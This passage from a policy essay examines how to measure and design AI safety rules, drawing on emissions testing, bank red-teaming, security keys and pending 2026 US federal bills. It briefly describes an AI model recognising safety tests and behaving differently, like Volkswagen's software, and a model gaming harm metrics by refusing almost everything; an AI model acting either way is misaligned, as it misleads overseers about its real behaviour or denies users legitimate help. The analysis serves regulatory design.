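Incident rates come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but they are hard to interpret. A company that starts looking properly for incidents will report more of them, and could seem more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look. A regulator needs to know how each company searches and how much people use its product before comparing the totals.

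The hours experts need to bypass a safeguard are a suitable measure for safeguards against deliberate misuse, because they show how much work an attacker would have to do. Suppose five skilled teams each get up to 40 hours to bypass a model's safeguards. One succeeds after six hours, another after 25, and three fail. Reporting that two of five teams succeeded within 40 hours, the fastest in six, is more informative than averaging the two successful times, which would ignore the teams that failed. The fastest time matters most, because attackers can share a method once one of them has found it.

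Hidden tests make it harder for developers to train a model to the test. An independent body writes the questions and keeps them secret, but it still has to run them on the developer's model, and each use increases the risk of a leak. It therefore needs a steady supply of new questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good.

The share of errors that operators catch is a suitable measure for rules on staff training and human oversight. The furniture retailer that planted errors in its chatbot's drafts could use it to compare two training courses. To have a 90% chance of telling a 60% correction rate from a 70% one, it would need about 470 planted errors for each course, or about 24 per agent if 20 agents took each course. In practice it would need somewhat more, because results from the same agent are not independent. It should also count the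 correct drafts that agents change unnecessarily.

Time to repair shows whether a company acts on what it learns, which many red-team reports leave unclear. The result depends on the starting point. The gap in Anthropic's filter went undiscovered for eleven months, and measuring from discovery would leave out all of that time. Companies should therefore record when a fault began, when they found it and when the repair reached every user.

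Combining measures makes them harder to game if cheating on one would worsen another. For example, a developer could lower its model's rate of harmful answers by making it refuse almost everything, but counting the harmless requests it refuses would expose this. If the figures carry legal consequences, companies will have more reason to manipulate them.

### When the harm is too rare to count

Some AI rules aim to prevent disasters that may never have happened. California's SB 53, for example, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people. Regulators cannot run experiments that cause such disasters, or wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. Ten years without one would still be compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 26%. That figure assumes the risk stays constant, which is unlikely as models change. Regulators must therefore rely on proxies, such as what a model can do, how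 long its safeguards withstand attacks by experts, and how often smaller incidents occur.

No one can therefore prove that a rule against catastrophes prevents them, and requiring such proof would eliminate useful rules along with useless ones. Requiring proof is reasonable for common harms. For example, a regulator that requires training to reduce chatbot errors should be able to find out whether customers get fewer wrong answers.

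But a rule meant to prevent rare events can still be tested at an earlier step. Serious breaches may be too rare at any one employer to measure, but researchers could test whether the annual phishing course made people click less, and they found little or no improvement. A course can't prevent breaches through safer behavior if behavior doesn't change. Even if people had clicked less, the course might still not have prevented breaches. Tests of intermediate steps are therefore better at showing that a rule doesn't work than at proving that it does.

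Regulators can test AI rules in the same way. To check red-teaming, someone could plant a known fault in a copy of a model and see whether the testers find it. A team that misses it would probably miss similar real faults, though a team that finds it might still miss more unusual ones. To check inspections, a second team can review the same files, as New York's Comptroller did with the published bias audits.

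## Rule designs that tie duties to results

Once a regulator can measure a result, it can attach a consequence to it, such as a fine, a compulsory repair or a delayed release. Regulating results this way is not always better than prescribing an activity. Regulators of factories, cars and houses have used all three types of rule, and their experience helps show when each works.

### Evidence on the three types of rule

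Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, base the choice of rule on how much firms differ and how easily a regulator can measure the result. A means-based rule suits firms that are alike, if the regulator knows a method that works. An outcome-based rule suits harms that an inspector can measure easily. If firms differ and the result is hard to measure, the regulator can require each firm to make its own plan for the risk. Such a rule still takes regulators a lot of work, because they have to intervene at several stages and "good management" is an ambiguous standard.

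Fourteen US states adopted planning rules of this kind for toxic chemicals. Factories had to study how they used the chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Massachusetts did not require them to carry out the plan. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such rules and found that the rules reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%. The benefit faded after about six years.

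The rules probably worked because a factory that wastes chemicals also wastes money, so planning revealed savings that managers already wanted. The fading effect fits this explanation, since factories would make the cheapest improvements first. But the factories reported their own releases, and the states had chosen to adopt the rules, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, accept that such strategies can help but doubt that the results are large or reliable enough for environmental policy to depend on them.

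Limits on car exhaust are outcome-based, since a carmaker may use any technology that keeps the car under the limit. They have worked well overall. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

Volkswagen nevertheless evaded the limits for years. From the 2009 model year, its diesel cars in the United States contained software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in the United States.

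The limit was clear, but the test was predictable and unlike normal driving. An AI model that recognises a safety test creates the same problem, and this may happen without any engineer planning it.

New Zealand had the opposite problem, because the result it required was too vague to test. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed instructions with set results, and the building code required "adequate" resistance to moisture from outside. Builders used new kinds of cladding that let water in, often over untreated timber that then rotted. In a 2009 estimate for the government, PricewaterhouseCoopers put the damage at 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion.

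Councils and private certifiers had approved these homes long before the rot appeared, and many of the builders had closed their companies by the time owners tried to sue. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) blames a lack of accountability in the system around the building code. An AI rule that requires "appropriate" safety and relies on a check before release could fail in the same way.

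### Replacing training with a technical control

Means-based rules can protect people very well if the prescribed means works. One such means is a hardware security key, a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or taps on a phone to log in. The key checks the website's address and responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use, even if the employee believes the page is real.

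Google and academic researchers tested several login protections against more than 350,000 real attempts to take over accounts and published the results in 2019.

| Protection | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

Google sells security keys, and people who choose to use one may be unusually careful. A 2022 attack on the internet company Cloudflare gives some independent support. At least 76 employees received text messages with a link to a fake login page, and three entered their passwords, but the attackers could not get in because every employee had to use a key. The communications company Twilio faced a similar attack at about the same time, and the attackers got into customer data.

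A regulator could therefore let an employer drop the phishing part of its annual course once every account requires a security key. An auditor would try to log in with a valid password but no key, and the duty to train would return if the attempt succeeded. An employer could cheat by handing out keys while leaving text-message codes available as a backup, so the auditor should test the backup too. At about $30 a key, a firm with 1,000 employees would pay about $60,000 to give each person two. The keys would not stop an employee from opening a harmful file or paying a false invoice.

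The same approach can work for some AI risks. The furniture retailer could have its software copy refund terms directly from the returns policy, so that agents no longer have to notice when the chatbot invents terms.

### Supervised attacks on banks

European financial regulators have turned red-teaming into a supervised procedure. The European Central Bank published its red-teaming framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires the firms that regulators select to undergo similar tests, normally at least every three years.

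An outside intelligence provider first studies which attackers are likely to target the bank and how they work. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the attack together, and the bank gives the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses.

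The regulator approves the scope and monitors the test. If the bank has carried it out properly, the regulator issues an attestation that authorities in other EU countries can rely on. There is no pass mark, so a bank whose defences failed badly can still get its attestation if it tested honestly and planned its repairs.

This removes much of the incentive to choose weak testers, and the largest banks must use external ones. A bank could still propose a narrow scope or promise slow repairs, but a regulator can limit both by setting repair deadlines and having the red team repeat the attacks that worked. The findings remain confidential because they describe holes in live banking systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tested banks suffer fewer breaches.

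AI developers could follow the same procedure for a model that runs only on their own computers. Like a bank, they can repair the system in place, so a repair plan is enough. A developer that plans to publish the model itself should have to finish the repairs first, because anyone who downloads a faulty version can keep it.

### Tests without warning

Unannounced tests show how people or systems perform on an ordinary day. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had smuggled banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department replaced the acting head of the screening agency and retrained staff, but two years later ABC reported that screeners were still failing more than half of such tests.

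A regulator could test an AI product by opening ordinary customer accounts and mixing test requests with normal use. If the rate of harmful answers exceeded a set limit, the developer would have to investigate and fix the fault by a deadline. Developers could try to identify the regulator's accounts, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests, so the regulator would need to change its accounts, payment methods and wording regularly. These tests can only examine a product already on sale, so they cannot replace a check before release.

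European car regulators combined the two methods after the Volkswagen scandal. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a test on real roads as well as one in the laboratory.

### Exemptions for equivalent results

A firm gains little from a compulsory activity if it already achieves the intended result. The payment card standard therefore lets companies replace many of its controls with their own. A regulator could similarly excuse an employer from training its staff on AI if they caught, for example, 90% of planted errors in a test run by an outside body. The exemption would last a year, or end sooner if staff scored below 90% in a later test.

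Exemptions give firms an incentive to improve their figures by reporting less. Under its Voluntary Protection Programs, the US workplace safety agency exempts employers with good safety records from routine inspections. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some participants had injury rates above their industry's average. An employer has fewer ways to inflate its results if the outside body chooses both the day of the test and the errors.

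### Incident reports that change the rule

Most incident rules require only a report. In US aviation, one agency must also learn from accidents, and another must respond to what it recommends. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days. The department may reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons.

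AI regulators could add an automatic trigger for reviewing their testing rules. If developers reported three incidents with the same cause within a year, the regulator would have to propose a change to those rules within 90 days or explain publicly why none was needed. Developers could avoid the trigger by describing similar incidents differently, so an independent investigator should determine the cause of each incident.

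AI developers could also stop looking for incidents. Aviation deals with this problem partly through a confidential NASA system, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can avoid a penalty. The same protection for AI developers should not cover deliberate acts or faults they knew about and did not fix.

### Liability and insurance

A legislator can also let a company choose its methods and make it pay for any harm that results. The US payment card industry did this with chip cards. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader generally had to cover the loss if someone paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had upgraded to chip readers.

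This could work without shop inspections because each fraudulent payment left a record of where it happened and how much it cost. Visa's figure has no comparison group, and some criminals moved to online payments, which chips do not protect. AI harms are often harder to trace, since a hospital might never learn that its attackers used a model or which model they used.

Insurance can make a company pay some of the cost of weak safeguards before anything goes wrong, because insurers should charge it a higher premium. Insurers can also act after a loss if a customer gave false answers about its safeguards. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics company that had overstated its use of extra login checks. The company agreed to the cancellation, which left it without cover for a ransomware attack. Such lawsuits give customers a reason to tell the truth,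 but checking the company's answer at the start might have prevented the loss.

Liability deters companies least when the potential disaster is largest. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the last $49 billion. Insurance may not close the gap because insurers normally cap what they will pay, and a company could put even less of its money at stake by placing risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Legislators who rely on liability still need direct rules for catastrophes.

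### Staggered starts and expiry dates

Research on security training suffered from a shortage of comparison groups. A legislator can avoid this problem by choosing at random which firms start first. If 2,000 employers had to introduce a new kind of AI training, half of them, chosen by lottery, could start in January and the rest a year later. The regulator would test both groups in December. Every employer would eventually have the duty, and the test results would help the regulator decide whether to keep it.

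Choosing workplaces for safety inspections at random makes it easier to measure the inspections' effects. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected and inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable job loss.

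The EU missed a chance to test the effect of its high-risk AI duties when it postponed them. It set the two start dates by type of system, so any later difference between the groups could be due to the systems themselves. Assigning the dates by lottery would have made the groups comparable, but it would also have left some job applicants unprotected for longer by chance, which is harder to defend to them than an administrative delay.

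A lottery needs many firms, so it could work for employers that use AI but not for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. Firms in the late group might also start complying early, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. The regulator should therefore compare the groups as the lottery formed them, whatever each firm did later.

An expiry date forces someone to use the results. The legislature passes the rule for, say, three years, and the regulator must publish an evaluation six months before it expires.

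A rule can also expire for reasons unrelated to its value. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress didn't revive it until November. Companies that dislike a rule could lobby legislators to let it lapse without a decision. One automatic six-month extension would protect a useful rule from a late vote without keeping a useless one for years.

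### Rewriting a bare duty to red-team

A law could say only that developers must "conduct red-teaming" before releasing a model. A developer could comply by having one employee spend an afternoon trying a list of old attacks. A stricter rule, aimed at the risk that criminals use a model to hack into hospitals, might read as follows.

Before a developer releases a model that can operate software by itself, five teams of security professionals must try to make it break into a replica of a hospital network. The regulator chooses the teams and pays them from a levy on developers. Each team has three members and 40 hours, and only steps the model carries out count. If one team succeeds, the developer must close that route before release. If two or more succeed, the developer must also pass a new test with five new teams. The regulator publishes the number of successes and the fastest time. The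 rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it after an independent review.

Each part closes a gap in the short version, and each has a price.

| Part | Gap it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: attack on a hospital | Testing only for harmless or easy problems | A realistic replica network, and less attention to other threats |
| Measure: successes within 40 hours | Reports that describe effort without results | 600 hours of expert work |
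| Tester: chosen and paid by the regulator | Testers who depend on the developer for work | Officials to run the system, and a greater risk of leaks |
| Threshold: two successes out of five | Launching regardless of the findings | Some wrong decisions in both directions |
| Consequence: repair and new test | Findings that nobody acts on | A later launch and another 600 hours |
| Review: expiry after three years | A test that continues after attackers change methods | An evaluation, and uncertainty for developers |

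At $300 an hour, 600 hours would cost $180,000, excluding the replica network. The threshold would also produce errors. If each team has a 10% chance of beating the safeguards, two or more will succeed about 8% of the time, and an adequate model will face an unnecessary second test. If each team has a 50% chance, the model will avoid the second test about 19% of the time. Using ten teams and allowing up to two successes would cut that 19% to about 5%, but double the cost.

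Paying the testers centrally may be worth the effort. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so central payment might achieve less without the rechecks.

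A developer could still train its model to refuse anything that mentions hospitals, or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. To prevent this, the regulator would have to vary the replica and retest the product on sale without warning. Even then, passing would show only that few skilled teams could succeed in a week, and a gang with six months might still succeed.

### The federal bills pending in December 2026

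Three bills in the US Congress on frontier AI, the most advanced models, would go beyond the disclosure duties in state laws and the voluntary White House accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

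The FRONTIER Act relies most on activities. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that its first version went to House committees on 23 July. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. Developers would choose their own risk thresholds, so the audit would in effect check whether they had kept their promises, even if those promises were weak.

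The July text does aim at a result for the very largest developers. Licensed verification organisations would assess whether these developers' safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This limit is weak because a developer could justify an enormous risk by forecasting enormous benefits.

Its treatment of verifiers is more promising. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. Few auditors face such a direct penalty for being wrong. Some verifiers might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, so that they could always point to a warning. The regulator could discourage this by making verifiers rank their findings and state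 which ones should stop a release.

Representative Trahan published a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the verification. Blocking a release is a strong consequence, but the bill's value would depend on the criteria for approval. The licence would be tied to a result if the model had to withstand attacks by independent experts, but not if developers only had to submit complete paperwork.

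The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to requiring results. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight.

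The outline that preceded the draft also lists familiar activities, including safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and backs them with civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's effect would depend largely on standards that officials have yet to write.

| Bill | Who tests | Main activities | Closest thing to a required result |
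|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers | Frameworks, audits, reports | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers | Applying for approval | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators | Frameworks, incident reports | Government safety standards |

SAFE AI's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given the pace of AI progress. An earlier duty to report test results, with no minimum score, would give officials data to use in setting their standards.

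### Early thresholds, small firms and scarce staff

Critics of such rules can fairly object that nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) similarly points out that the evaluations and audits in a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June would depend on methods that do not exist yet. A threshold set too early could block safe models or reassure people about dangerous ones. It could also be hard to change once companies had built their products around it.

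The objection is strongest against a permanent threshold for a poorly understood risk. It is weaker if developers first report results for a year and the regulator then sets a limit with an expiry date. Waiting for a perfect measure also lets companies keep deciding for themselves what is safe enough.

Even the simplest threshold, the one that decides whom a law covers, can become outdated. The July FRONTIER text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The regulator would review this threshold every two years, taking account of more efficient training methods, but could only raise it. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the threshold should fall instead. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes another federal draft with a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and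 a revenue test of $500 million.

Small firms have a different complaint, that the cost falls hardest on them. The $180,000 red-team test would take 3.6% of annual revenue at a company with $5 million in sales, but only 0.0036% at one with $5 billion. Large companies might even welcome a rule that their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Basing the levy on revenue would spread the cost more fairly. Small firms that build on someone else's tested model could also rely on the original test unless they weaken the model's safeguards.

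The July FRONTIER text exempts small firms from its framework and audit duties, which apply only once a developer and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would be exempt. Spending alone would be a better test, because such a laboratory is not small in any sense that matters for safety.

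Results-based rules also need more expert staff than rules that only require completion logs, and SAFE AI would need the most. If the government placed six evaluators, as many as METR has at Anthropic, in each of ten companies, it would need 60 evaluators, plus staff to supervise them and write the standards. The EU's evaluation unit started with well under 60 people.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would move much of this work to private verifiers, but officials would still have to check the verifiers. Rechecking a random sample of their tests, as researchers did in Gujarat, would take fewer people than repeating every test. A regulator with very few experts might do better to enforce one well-tested threshold for the most serious risk than to collect reports that nobody has time to read on 20 risks.
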